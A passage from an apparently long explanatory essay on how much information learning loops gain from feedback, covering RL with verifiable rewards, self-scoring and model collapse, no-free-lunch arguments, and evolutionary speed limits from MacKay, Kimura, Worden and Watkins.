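Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make 208 bits. Everything else in the model was fixed before training, so training could only pick one of 2^208 possible models. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 verdicts, but almost none of the information those verdicts could have carried ended up in the weights. It is hard to see how 208 bits could contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer answers.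 They also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Some of the gain may not be better reasoning, because the paper also reports another group's evaluation in which the model scored 88 per cent on the same benchmark before this training.

Tan and colleagues measured the stored information directly. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions with supervised learning and with GRPO, a form of RLVR that compares several answers to the same question. Both methods ended at about 94 per cent accuracy. They then measured how much better each adapter predicted its training answers than comparable unseen ones, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples,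 and GRPO about 57.

Another training set contained planted secrets, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious person, which the model could know only by memorising them. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of those in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none of the bits in either. Under GRPO, the model never sampled a correct eight-digit number, so it was never rewarded for one.

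The two-digit codes are a different case. For each of those that appeared most often, GRPO drew 1,536 answers, and up to ten were right. A program that wrote down the first rewarded answer would have had the whole code after a single success. The verdicts contained enough information, but GRPO's small updates hardly used it. So a limit on bits per verdict explains the failure on eight-digit numbers, but for any two-digit code that GRPO did hit, the bottleneck was the training method. (In a simpler test, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger trained models to memorise one random value in 60 small runs and reported the predicted advantage for supervised learning.)

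More bits are not always better. Suppose a problem has 1,000 equally good proofs. A model that trains on one reference proof has to absorb about 10 bits to learn which of the 1,000 it is, and those bits have nothing to do with correctness. A verdict carries none of those bits, because all 1,000 proofs would pass. Li and colleagues think this is why training on verdicts often carries over to other tasks. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that supervised training can't separate the useful features of an example from the incidental ones, while random features cancel out over many scored attempts. These arguments help explain why so few bits can be enough, but they apply only to a model that can already produce acceptable answers.

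### Feedback in words

A scorer can also identify what went wrong. In the hidden-string example, it could return the position of the first wrong digit. All earlier digits must then be right, and the generator can correct the wrong one. The table compares this with other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback on each guess | Average bits from the first random guess | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.00002 | About a million on average |
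| Number of matching digits | 3.2 | 21 at most, flipping one digit at a time |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 2.0 | 11 on average |
| Positions of all wrong digits | 20 | 2 at most |

A simple loop finishes sooner when given the position of the first error than when given the number of matches, even though the position carries fewer bits. The number of matches depends on all 20 digits, so extracting all the information in it takes carefully chosen guesses and a lot of calculation. The loop can use the position immediately because it identifies a wrong digit. For a generator with limited computing power, the form of the feedback can matter as much as the number of bits.

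Error messages also differ in how much information they carry. "Test failed" carries at most one bit, while a message that gives the line and the missing variable identifies one of many possible faults. But the generator has to interpret the message correctly, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may blame the wrong cause even when the error trace is accurate. They order training methods by how much each compresses such feedback, from training on the full text of a critique to reducing it to a single number.

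GEPA, a system that improves prompts without changing the model's weights, uses the full text (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*). In each round, it runs a prompt on a few examples and gives a language model the transcripts and the evaluator's comments, such as compiler errors. The language model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA adds it to an archive. It chooses prompts to revise in later rounds from those that do best on at least one validation example.

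GEPA beat GRPO by 10 per cent on average over four tasks, and by up to 20 per cent on a single task, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. This fits the arithmetic, since one explained failure can contain more information than dozens of verdicts. But the two methods received different information. On questions that require finding several documents, for example, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the system had missed, while GRPO got only a score. GEPA also changes a prompt, while GRPO changes weights. The comparison therefore shows that a loop with richer feedback can need far fewer attempts, but not how much of the reduction comes from the extra information and how much from changing a prompt instead of weights.

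### No free lunch

All these methods assume that one candidate's score helps predict the scores of others. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready examined what happens without this assumption. They considered a finite set of candidates, every possible way of assigning scores to them, and search methods that never test the same candidate twice. They showed that all such methods perform equally well when averaged over all the assignments with equal weight. On average, hill climbing finds good scores no faster than random guessing, or than a method that deliberately moves towards worse candidates.

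Giving equal weight to every assignment of scores to candidates is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. The scores already seen then carry no information about the next one, so it doesn't matter how the search picks its next candidate.

The 21-try method for the hidden string works because the scores follow a known rule. If each of the 1,048,576 strings could have any of 21 scores, identifying the full assignment of scores to strings would take about 4.6 million bits. Knowing that the score counts matching digits leaves only 20 bits of uncertainty, because there is one possible assignment for each possible hidden string. By this measure, the rule provides nearly all of the information, and the search learns the remaining 20 bits from its tries.

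William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks built a general claim on such comparisons in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted one with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the active information of the assisted search. For a single guess by the generator that gets 80 per cent of digits right, the active information is the 13.6 bits from before. Dembski and Marks hold that a search never creates active information and only moves it from elsewhere, such as from a programmer who knew about the target.

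*The Search for a Search* (2010) argues that finding a good search is itself a search, and at least as hard as the original one. If we draw a search at random, without favouring any target, its average chance of success is p. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can then succeed with probability q or more, because a larger fraction would push the average above p. By this bound, at most one in 12,000 randomly drawn generators could match the one with 80 per cent accuracy.

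The mathematics is correct, but critics reject the assumption of equal weights. Olle Häggström (2007) objects in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that the assumption describes a world where similar candidates have unrelated scores, nothing like the problems people or organisms face. When every problem in a set has equal weight, the theorem covers only sets that stay the same however the scores are reshuffled among the candidates. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint (2003) showed in *On Classes of Functions for Which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that almost no sets have this property. Match-counting scores lack it, because shuffling a million of them would destroy the pattern.

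The same objection applies to the search for a search. Language models are trained on text from a world full of regularities, not drawn at random from all possible generators. We therefore can't infer how hard it is to train one from how hard it would be to find one by a random draw.

For outside facts, the claim that search only moves information is close to the open-loop bound, and accepting it doesn't require accepting any conclusion about design. Even if the claim is true, the generator can improve. When a scorer that has the hidden string passes 20 bits to a generator that had none, the total may be unchanged, but the generator can now produce the string. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of loop. Wolpert and Macready themselves proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that it fails for some forms of self-play, in which candidates compete to produce a champion. In those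 cases, some methods are better than others even when averaged over all possible games.

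## What happens when the model scores its own output?

A language model can both generate answers and score them, so the loop can run without a test suite, laboratory or human grader. By the data processing inequality, such a loop can't add outside facts, but it may still help the model make better use of what it already has. How much the model improves depends mainly on how much better it is at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

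### Training without any score

In the simplest case, nobody judges anything. A model writes text, and its successor trains to predict that text. Let Q be the old model's output distribution and R the new model's. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output and D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Training can't change H(Q), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q, so perfect training produces an exact copy. Hector Zenil and colleagues conclude from this, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, that pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement.

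Real training uses a finite sample, so the copy drifts. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of answers. In each round, we draw N samples, and their frequencies become the next model's probabilities. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 samples 37 per cent of the time. Its probability then becomes zero, and later rounds can't bring it back. We can measure variety by V, the chance that two random outputs differ. Zenil and colleagues show that a round reduces V, on average, to (1 − 1/N)V. With 100 samples per round, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds, and eventually only one answer survives.

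Which answer survives depends on chance. Sampling isn't biased towards any answer, so each answer's frequency stays the same on average, and an answer that starts at 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If a model starts by giving the right answer 30 per cent of the time on every question, it ends up always right on about 30 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average score on single attempts hasn't changed, but further attempts at a question no longer help.

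Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported such a decline in *Nature* in 2024, and researchers now call it model collapse. Li and colleagues summarize this work as showing that rare patterns appear too rarely in the samples and that errors reinforce themselves. The resampling example reproduces only the loss of rare patterns. Neural networks can also make training errors that are all in the same direction, which lowers accuracy too.

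Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data. The damage is greatest when generated text replaces real text, and keeping real data in the mix limits it. Zenil and colleagues give a simple model of why. Let P be the distribution of the real data, and let each new model be a mixture:

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real data by 1 − α_t, where α_t is the share of real data in that round. With 10 per cent real data in every round, less than a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 rounds. If the share shrinks towards zero, the difference can still disappear, depending on the sum of the shares over all rounds. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the difference is left after 99 rounds. With shares that shrink faster, such as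 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference never disappears.

Real data are an outside signal, so this loop is open. Retaining real data protects the model from collapse but doesn't make it better than the data, because the model can only approach P.

### The gap between generating and judging

If the loop trains only on answers that a judge accepts, the next model learns to imitate those answers rather than everything the current model produces.

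In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the generation-verification gap to measure how much this helps. The gap is the average quality of the answers after filtering or reweighting by the judge's scores, minus their average quality before. Suppose a model writes ten answers and four are right. It then judges them, and accepts three of the four right answers and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent and the gap is 20 points, even though the model misjudged three of the ten answers.

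In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a fraction a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, accuracy after filtering is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b. The answers also have to differ in quality, or selecting among them doesn't help. The training step has to reproduce the filtered answers well enough, because any quality lost there reduces the gain.

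Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from base models of several families and collected one verdict on each answer. On school and competition mathematics, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, although they got some questions right. Larger models did better, and when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Most models had no gap on questions that ask for a stored fact, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. This fits the distinction between facts and consequences, because a model can check a calculation by redoing the steps but gains little from looking at a proposed date if it doesn't know the correct one.

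Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, regardless of the model's capacity, while the variety of answers declined. The earlier example suggests why. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a perfectly trained successor produces only answers that the judge accepts, including wrong ones. Judging them again removes nothing, so accuracy stays at 60 per cent. If the judge's mistakes were independent each time, every round would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by a/b, or 2.25, and accuracy would rise to 77 and then 88 per cent.

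Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that self-improvement works by sharpening, which means moving probability onto good answers the model could already produce. On this account, a model that ranks answers better than it samples them can improve by learning to sample the answers it ranks highly, until its sampling agrees with its ranking.

### How the gap closes over time

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict the whole course of such training. They call the model a solver when it answers directly, and a verifier when it samples several answers, scores them and picks one. They measure each by its uncertainty, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. Lower uncertainty counts as higher capability.

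Write U_s for the solver's uncertainty, U_v for the verifier's, and G for the difference U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives both down:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants to be fitted. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for G alone, with the solution

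G(t) = b/k + (G_0 − b/k) e^{−k(α−β)t}.

The gap shrinks exponentially from its starting value, G_0, to a remainder, b/k. Over the whole run, the solver's uncertainty falls by α/(α − β) times the usable gap, G_0 − b/k, which is the part that closes. If the verifier doesn't improve, β is zero and the solver's uncertainty falls by exactly the usable gap. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the drop is twice as large.

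Sun and colleagues trained several small models on their own selected answers for ten epochs. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty. Its accuracy rose from 30 to 45 per cent on competition mathematics and from 73 to 89 per cent on school mathematics. Accuracy was measured on the same questions the model had practised on, though it never saw the correct answers.

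The accuracy gains are better evidence than the exponential fit. Many processes that level off look exponential over ten points, and the researchers call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern without deriving it from how networks learn. Their measure is also biased towards the result, because the verifier discards answers with low scores and then picks the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. Its uncertainty will therefore usually be below the solver's, however well it judges. Training then lowers this uncertainty directly. A model can also become more certain of wrong answers, and only comparing its answers with the correct ones can show whether it has.

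A further experiment replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. This raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy on competition mathematics by only about one more point, and it made little difference whether the outside answers came early, late or evenly spread. For Llama-3.2-3B, the outside answers raised accuracy by about three points on competition mathematics and lowered it by about one on school mathematics. Most of the improvement in these runs therefore needed no outside answers.

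### Majority voting

A loop can also score answers without asking the model to judge them. It asks the model the same question many times, counts the final answers, and treats the most common one as correct. When the loop uses reinforcement learning, it then rewards each attempt that gave that answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, independently on each try. A majority of 5 votes is right 68 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2 per cent of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than each of the wrong ones, even if it gets less than half of the total.

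Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. A single attempt at each question gets 36 right on average. If training on majority votes makes the model always give its most common answer, it gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Random resampling with no score would leave the average at 36.

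The votes depend only on the model's own outputs, so they added no outside facts. The extra 24 correct answers came from repeated sampling, which revealed the model's most common answer, and from training, which made the model give that answer every time. Taking the more common digit worked the same way in the earlier example of a generator that gets each hidden digit right 80 per cent of the time.

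But before training, 20 attempts would have produced at least one correct answer to almost every question. After training, the model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong however many attempts it makes. The loop provides no way to tell which 40, because the model now gives the same answer on every attempt at each question. Every attempt therefore earns the same reward, the votes provide no more information, and learning stops.

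A model's answers can also easily agree without being useful. A model that answered "7" to every question would earn the full reward. Majority voting therefore works only while the model's answers still reflect an attempt to solve the problem and its wrong answers are more scattered than its correct ones.

### A judge without an anchor

In the examples so far, the judge's standards stayed the same, but they can change if the judge trains on its own verdicts. Li and colleagues describe such a case from their ongoing work, in which they were training a model to judge whether replies met a list of requirements, such as being concise or using a certain format. In one version, the judge received no list and had to infer the requirements from the conversation. Each round of training used the judge's verdicts from the round before.

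The judge accepted fewer replies in each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. The replies were the same in every round, so the judge had become stricter. Each criticism looked reasonable on its own, so the problem was not visible from within the loop.

Li and colleagues give no figures, so this is only an anecdote. They present it as the decline that the data processing inequality predicts, but the inequality doesn't predict that the judge will become stricter. It is equally consistent with a judge that comes to accept everything. Whether a judge accepts everything or rejects everything, right and wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, so the generation-verification gap is zero.

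Li and colleagues also tested a judge that did receive the requirements. They had it score 1,000 replies 16 times each, and the 16 rounds agreed on every requirement for only 24 per cent of the replies. Reinforcement learning with this unreliable judge still gave good results, including on tasks unlike those in training. Li and colleagues explain that random errors cancel out over many examples, while errors in a consistent direction add up. The written requirements came from outside the model and kept the judge's average verdict steady.

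A model is likely to make consistent errors when it judges its own work, because it judges its mistakes with the same weights that produced them. Zenil and colleagues found a hint of this in 26 language models predicting simple digit sequences. They measured how each model's predictions differed from what an ideal mixture of short programs could predict. These differences were more alike between models of the same family (a correlation of 0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). They chose this test after an earlier one had shown no family effect, and they call the finding exploratory.

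### Self-verified distillation

The best evidence that self-scoring can work comes from *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026). Lee and Liang used Qwen3 models already trained extensively in reasoning, and about 88,000 mathematics, science and coding questions without the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each solution in three ways: it guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each check ran five times, and the model then trained on the solutions that passed every time.

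The table gives the average change on two test benchmarks per subject, in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The largest gain was Qwen3-4B's rise from 59.3 to 69.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain equals three more correct answers, although the researchers averaged the scores over ten runs. The smallest model got slightly worse on one science benchmark.

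Training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered coding solutions lowered its scores on both coding benchmarks. In mathematics, filtering by simply asking whether each solution was correct raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. Very strict checking worked badly when the model wrote few solutions, because too few passed to train on.

Lee and Liang also mention Simple Self-Distillation, another method from 2026, which improved code generation by training on unfiltered output. Even "unfiltered" training can include some selection, because loops rarely sample from a model's exact distribution. Lee and Liang, for example, use settings that make likely tokens even more likely and cut off the least likely ones, and they discard unfinished solutions. The improvement from Simple Self-Distillation therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that self-imitation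 only produces a copy.

Lee and Liang also let the original Qwen3-4B, without further training, write up to eight solutions to each test question and check them in the same way, which takes up to 168 calls to the model. It scored 68.0 per cent on the AIME and 45.3 per cent on HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The trained model scored 69.3 and 46.0 per cent with one call per question. So the original model could already reach almost the same scores with more computation. Training let it reach them in a single attempt, a kind of gain that is captured by usable information but not by mutual information.

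Some information came from outside the model. People had collected the questions, which determined what the model practised but didn't show it how to answer. The design of the three checks came from a benchmark of unsolved questions. The researchers also used validation questions with known answers to choose which saved version of the model to keep. That choice can't have added much information, since choosing among 16 versions, for example, conveys at most 4 bits. The model produced both the solutions and the verdicts on them. The most likely explanation is that computation made the model's existing knowledge usable.

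This conflicts with a result from Sun and colleagues, who compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The most trained version, which had been through reinforcement learning, had little gap left to close. Lee and Liang's models had also been through such training and still improved. Their stricter checks may have opened a gap that a simpler judge would not have, as the comparison with the simple question suggests. But Lee and Liang report only one round, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gains would continue.

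### Self-play without outside data

AlphaZero also learned from its own output and kept improving for far more than a handful of rounds. Training narrowed the gap between the moves the network chose on its own and the better moves it found with search. But the improved network made the next search better, so the gap kept reopening.

Zenil and colleagues state that a system can generate all its own training data and still improve if the standard for success is independent of it. For AlphaZero, that standard was the rules of the game, which stayed the same however the player changed. A proof checker can provide such a standard for a system that writes proofs, and a timing test can do so for a system that writes programs.

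An evaluation can be independent without adding new facts. The rules of chess add none, but they provide a correct verdict that the player can't influence. A model that scores its own output has only its own estimate, which may be wrong and may shift with training.

The condition is harder to meet in ordinary language. A model that invents multiplication problems and checks its answers with a calculator meets it, but one that invents essay questions and marks its own essays doesn't. A model that marks by majority vote among its own answers also learns nothing from questions it always answers the same way, so the loop should favour questions that split the vote. But ambiguous questions split the vote too, and distinguishing them from hard ones requires some other check.

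### From a toy experiment to the singularity

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops using short computer programs that produce sequences of 0s and 1s. They listed 11,250 such programs and chose 48 as targets. Each loop started with the first eight digits of a target's sequence and searched for programs that matched them. It then added one digit in each of 14 rounds.

In the closed loop, the digit came from the program that the loop currently ranked highest. A second version received the true digit at a random position, and a third requested the true digit at the position where its leading candidates disagreed most. The test was to predict 64 further digits, where random guessing gets half right.

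| Source of each new digit | Final accuracy | Targets identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own best program | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit where candidates disagree | 100% | 100% |

The closed loop stayed close to its starting accuracy. In all three versions, the chosen programs agreed perfectly with the digits the loop had accepted, so internal consistency did not indicate whether a loop was improving.

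The result is convincing, but it was largely predictable from arithmetic. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely programs takes about 13.5 bits, and eight binary digits provide at most 8. The closed loop had no way to get the remaining bits, while the other two received up to 14 more. As with the hidden string of twenty digits, the target can't be derived from the information the closed loop has.

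The closed loop in this experiment accepted each prediction as true, so it tested self-imitation rather than self-scoring. It also could not produce the kind of gain that Lee and Liang found, where the answer follows from information the model already contains.

Another experiment by Zenil and colleagues comes closer to that case. They kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let the search consider longer and longer programs. Averaging over all the programs that fitted those digits gave 75 per cent accuracy on the next 64, compared with 54 per cent for a small transformer trained on the same digits. More computing improved the predictions without any new digits. The comparison favours the search because it had a list of the possible kinds of program, while the transformer had no such information.

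The paper's subtitle states a much larger conclusion, that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve their own design in an accelerating cycle. The researchers use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building and testing explicit models, such as programs or equations. Any system that does this counts, including a neural network.

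The paper's data support the claim that a loop which only imitates itself doesn't improve. A claim about how near the singularity is would also require showing that the systems people are building are loops of this kind, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that. It says that programs that run tests, provers that use proof checkers and agents that do experiments are not closed, even if no person takes part. It also describes two frontier systems, Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models. The paper gives no probability or date for the singularity and says that its experiments establish no universal theorem about language models. Its results support a conditional claim, that a system can improve itself only if it faces a test it can't pass merely by agreeing with itself.

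They also say that a system would count against their thesis if it kept improving across changing domains, by outside measures, without building explicit models or having an independent evaluator. Lee and Liang's models improved by outside measures in three subjects with no evaluator except themselves, so self-scoring can at least start such an improvement. But those models had only one round of training, which doesn't show that the improvement would continue, and in Song and colleagues' experiments the gap disappeared after a few rounds.

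## Can recombination add information?

Many loops build new candidates out of parts of earlier ones. Population geneticists have long studied the same operation in sexual reproduction, where a child takes part of its genome from each parent and natural selection then keeps only some of the children. Researchers disagree about how much information a species can gain this way. According to *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), one estimate for humans is about a bit per generation and another is up to 10,000 times higher. The higher estimate depends on recombination.

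### Mutation alone

The higher estimate comes from the physicist David MacKay, who published it in 1999 and again in chapter 19 of his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome is a string of G binary digits, which we call digits to avoid confusion with bits of information. Each digit has a good value and a bad value, and an individual's fitness is its number of good digits, as in the match-counting scorer for the hidden string. In every generation the population doubles, and the less fit half dies before reproducing.

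In one version of the model, each child copies a single parent, with random mutations. Suppose a fraction f of the parent's digits are good and mutation flips u digits on average. Then, on average, fu flips break good digits and (1 − f)u repair bad ones, so the child has u(2f − 1) fewer good digits than its parent.

Mutation also makes the children differ from each other, and selection can use the differences. Removing the lower half of a bell-shaped distribution raises its mean by 0.8 standard deviations and cuts its variance to 36 per cent. Mutation adds a variance of about u in each generation. The two effects balance when the variance before selection is 1.57u, and selection then raises the mean by 0.8 × √(1.57u), which is √u. The net gain per generation is

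√u − u(2f − 1).

More mutations give selection more variation to act on but also do more damage. The best number of mutations is u = 1/(4(2f − 1)²), which gains 1/(4(2f − 1)) digits per generation. When 62.5 per cent of the digits are good, the best number is four and the gain is one digit. When three quarters are good, the best number is one and the gain is half a digit. The gain doesn't depend on the length of the genome. MacKay summarises this as a gain of up to roughly 1 bit per generation. Progress is faster at the very start, when about half the digits are bad and a mutation is as likely to help as to harm. By this approximation, going from half the digits right to all of them takes about G generations.

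### Mutation replaced by mixing

In the other version, a child takes each digit at random from one of two parents. Suppose G is 10,000 and all the digits start out random. The average genome has 5,000 good digits, with a standard deviation of 50. The first round of selection raises the average by 40 and narrows the standard deviation to 30.

If the survivors only copied themselves, selection would soon leave nothing but copies of one genome. In a population of 1,000, this would be the best of the original genomes, with about 5,160 good digits, and progress would stop there.

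Suppose the survivors now mix in pairs. Two parents differ at about 5,000 positions, and at each of these the child has an even chance of getting the good digit. On average, a child has as many good digits as the average of its two parents, so mixing alone improves nothing. But the number of good digits varies among the children of one couple, with a standard deviation of 35, and differences between couples raise the standard deviation for the whole generation to 41. The next round of selection can therefore add another 33 good digits, and after a few generations the gain settles at about 31 per round.

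The general formula comes from the same kind of balance as before. The variance before selection, V, has two parts: half of what the last selection left, or 0.18V, and Gf(1 − f)/2 from the mixing. This gives V = 0.61Gf(1 − f). Selection adds 0.8√V, so the gain per generation is

0.62 × √(G f(1 − f)),

which is of the order of √G.

When three quarters of the digits are good, recombination gains 27 digits per generation. For selection to gain as much from mutation, each child would need about 730 mutations, which would break 365 more digits than they repaired. Recombination produces the same variety without breaking more digits than it repairs. With recombination, the whole genome becomes good in about 250 generations, compared with about 10,000 for mutation alone.

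The population has to be large enough to keep good digits from dying out by chance. Recombination can't bring back a good digit that every individual has lost, and any single digit gives only a small advantage, of the order of 1/√G. In a population not much larger than √G, which is 100 here, many good digits would be lost by chance.

### The speed limits of Kimura and Worden

Motoo Kimura reached a much lower figure in 1961. He measured genetic information by how improbable a result would be without selection. A version of a gene with frequency p takes over a population by chance with probability p, so if selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. During the takeover, the population loses a share of its potential offspring in each generation because not everyone has the best genes. Geneticists call this share the load. Over the whole takeover, the load adds up to ln(1/p), so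 the population gains 1.44 bits per unit of load. A species that can sustain a load of 0.2 in each generation gains 0.29 bits per generation. MacKay, whom Worden quotes, read Kimura as setting a maximum of 1 bit per generation for a population that doubles in that time.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and meant it to hold for sexual reproduction too. If couples have n children on average, the species gains at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is 1 bit for four children and 3 bits for sixteen. All the parts of the organism share this total, so a single part typically gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden counts only genetic information that shows in the phenotype (the body and behaviour). A population with equal numbers of blue and brown eyes that becomes entirely blue-eyed gains one bit, as does one whose spread of body weights narrows from 10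 kilograms to 5.

In his 2022 reply to MacKay, Worden objects that MacKay never defines a useful kind of information, because only a privileged observer could tell which digits are good. He also argues that fitness is "at the very least" a product of many factors rather than a sum, so it is zero if any factor is zero. For example, whether a protein folds correctly depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions needs all of its enzymes.

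MacKay's model breaks the speed limit even by Worden's own measure. If each digit decided one visible trait, such as eye colour, recombination would settle 10,000 traits in about 250 generations, or 40 bits per generation. Worden's limit for couples with four children is 1 bit per generation. The limit therefore can't hold for selection in general, and Worden's argument depends on showing that real organisms differ from the model.

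Multiplying the effects of genes isn't enough to support the objection, because selection in the model depends only on how individuals rank. If every good gene multiplied fitness by the same factor, individuals with more good genes would still rank higher, and the same half would survive. The objection applies when one wrong part makes all the others useless. Worden believes this is typical of eyes and brains, but he concedes that his 1995 proof was not rigorous.

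### Correct digits and readable bits

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the lower figure to estimate how much meaningful DNA a mammal can have. If selection removes half of the children, he argued, the gene pool gains at most 1 bit per generation. Copying errors damage about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and removing each harmful mutation requires one death. Selection could then maintain about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

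Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his argument, but its results differed from his calculation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added both results to the post and withdrew the calculation, but kept his general view that evolution is slow.

MacKay's model explains the inverse square. If each of a genome's G digits mutates with probability m, mutation damages about mG digits per generation. Without recombination, selection repairs about one digit per generation, so it can keep up only if G is below about 1/m. With recombination, selection repairs about √G digits, and the limit rises to about 1/m². For m = 10⁻⁸, this is 10¹⁶ positions, while the human genome has about 3 billion. Jeff, a commenter on the post, had pointed to both limits in MacKay's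 textbook.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky objected that the two sides were counting different things. The choice of which 1,000 of 2,000 individuals survive could encode almost 2,000 bits, because so many different choices are possible. An observer could read a message of that length from which individuals survived, but Yudkowsky doubted that all of that information ends up in a gene pool that sex reshuffles.

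The way of counting does matter early on. After the first round of selection in MacKay's model, 5,040 of the 10,000 digits are good, a gain of 40. Each digit in a survivor's genome then has a 50.4 per cent chance of being good, so someone who didn't know the good values would learn only 0.46 bits about them by reading all 10,000 digits of one survivor.

The difference disappears as selection continues. After about 84 generations, three quarters of the digits are good, and one genome contains about 1,900 readable bits, or 22 per generation. At the end, all 10,000 digits are good, so all 10,000 bits are readable. Under MacKay's assumptions, a recombining population gains far more than 1 bit per generation by either count, so the difference in what the parties count doesn't settle the dispute in favour of the lower figure.

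### A message in a fly's genome

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* uses a thought experiment to define readable information without a privileged observer. Alice is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce, following a code she and Bob agreed on, and releases them after many generations. Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The most information Alice can send is the most that selection can put into a genome. Because Bob may catch only one fly, she can't encode the message in the mixture of different flies, the kind of information Yudkowsky wanted to exclude.

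Watkins calculates how much of the message survives mutation in the long run. Let L be the length of the genome and p the share of digits that match Alice's ideal. Mutation lowers this share by 2m(p − ½) in each generation, and selection raises it by 0.8 standard deviations, so they balance when

2m(p − ½) = 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/L).

In a very long genome, p is close to ½, which gives p − ½ ≈ 0.2/(m√L). The genome then carries about 2.9 × L × (p − ½)² bits. The length cancels out, leaving

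0.115/m².

With m = 0.001, this is about 115,000 bits. In a genome of ten million digits, only 56 per cent of the digits would match the ideal. But Alice could repeat each bit of her message across 1,000 digits, and a majority vote among them would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Without recombination, Watkins finds a capacity on the order of (log N)/m, where N is the population size. For 500 flies and the same mutation rate, this is about 7,000 bits. To match the sexual population's capacity, an asexual population would need a size that increases exponentially with 1/m, which is impossible in practice.

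These are approximations, not a theorem. The formula also assumes every digit of a child can come from a different parent. Watkins ran simulations with two parents per child, mutation rates from 0.1 to 0.001 and genomes of up to a million digits. Capacity was somewhat lower, but the advantage of sex was still large at low mutation rates.

### A general bound

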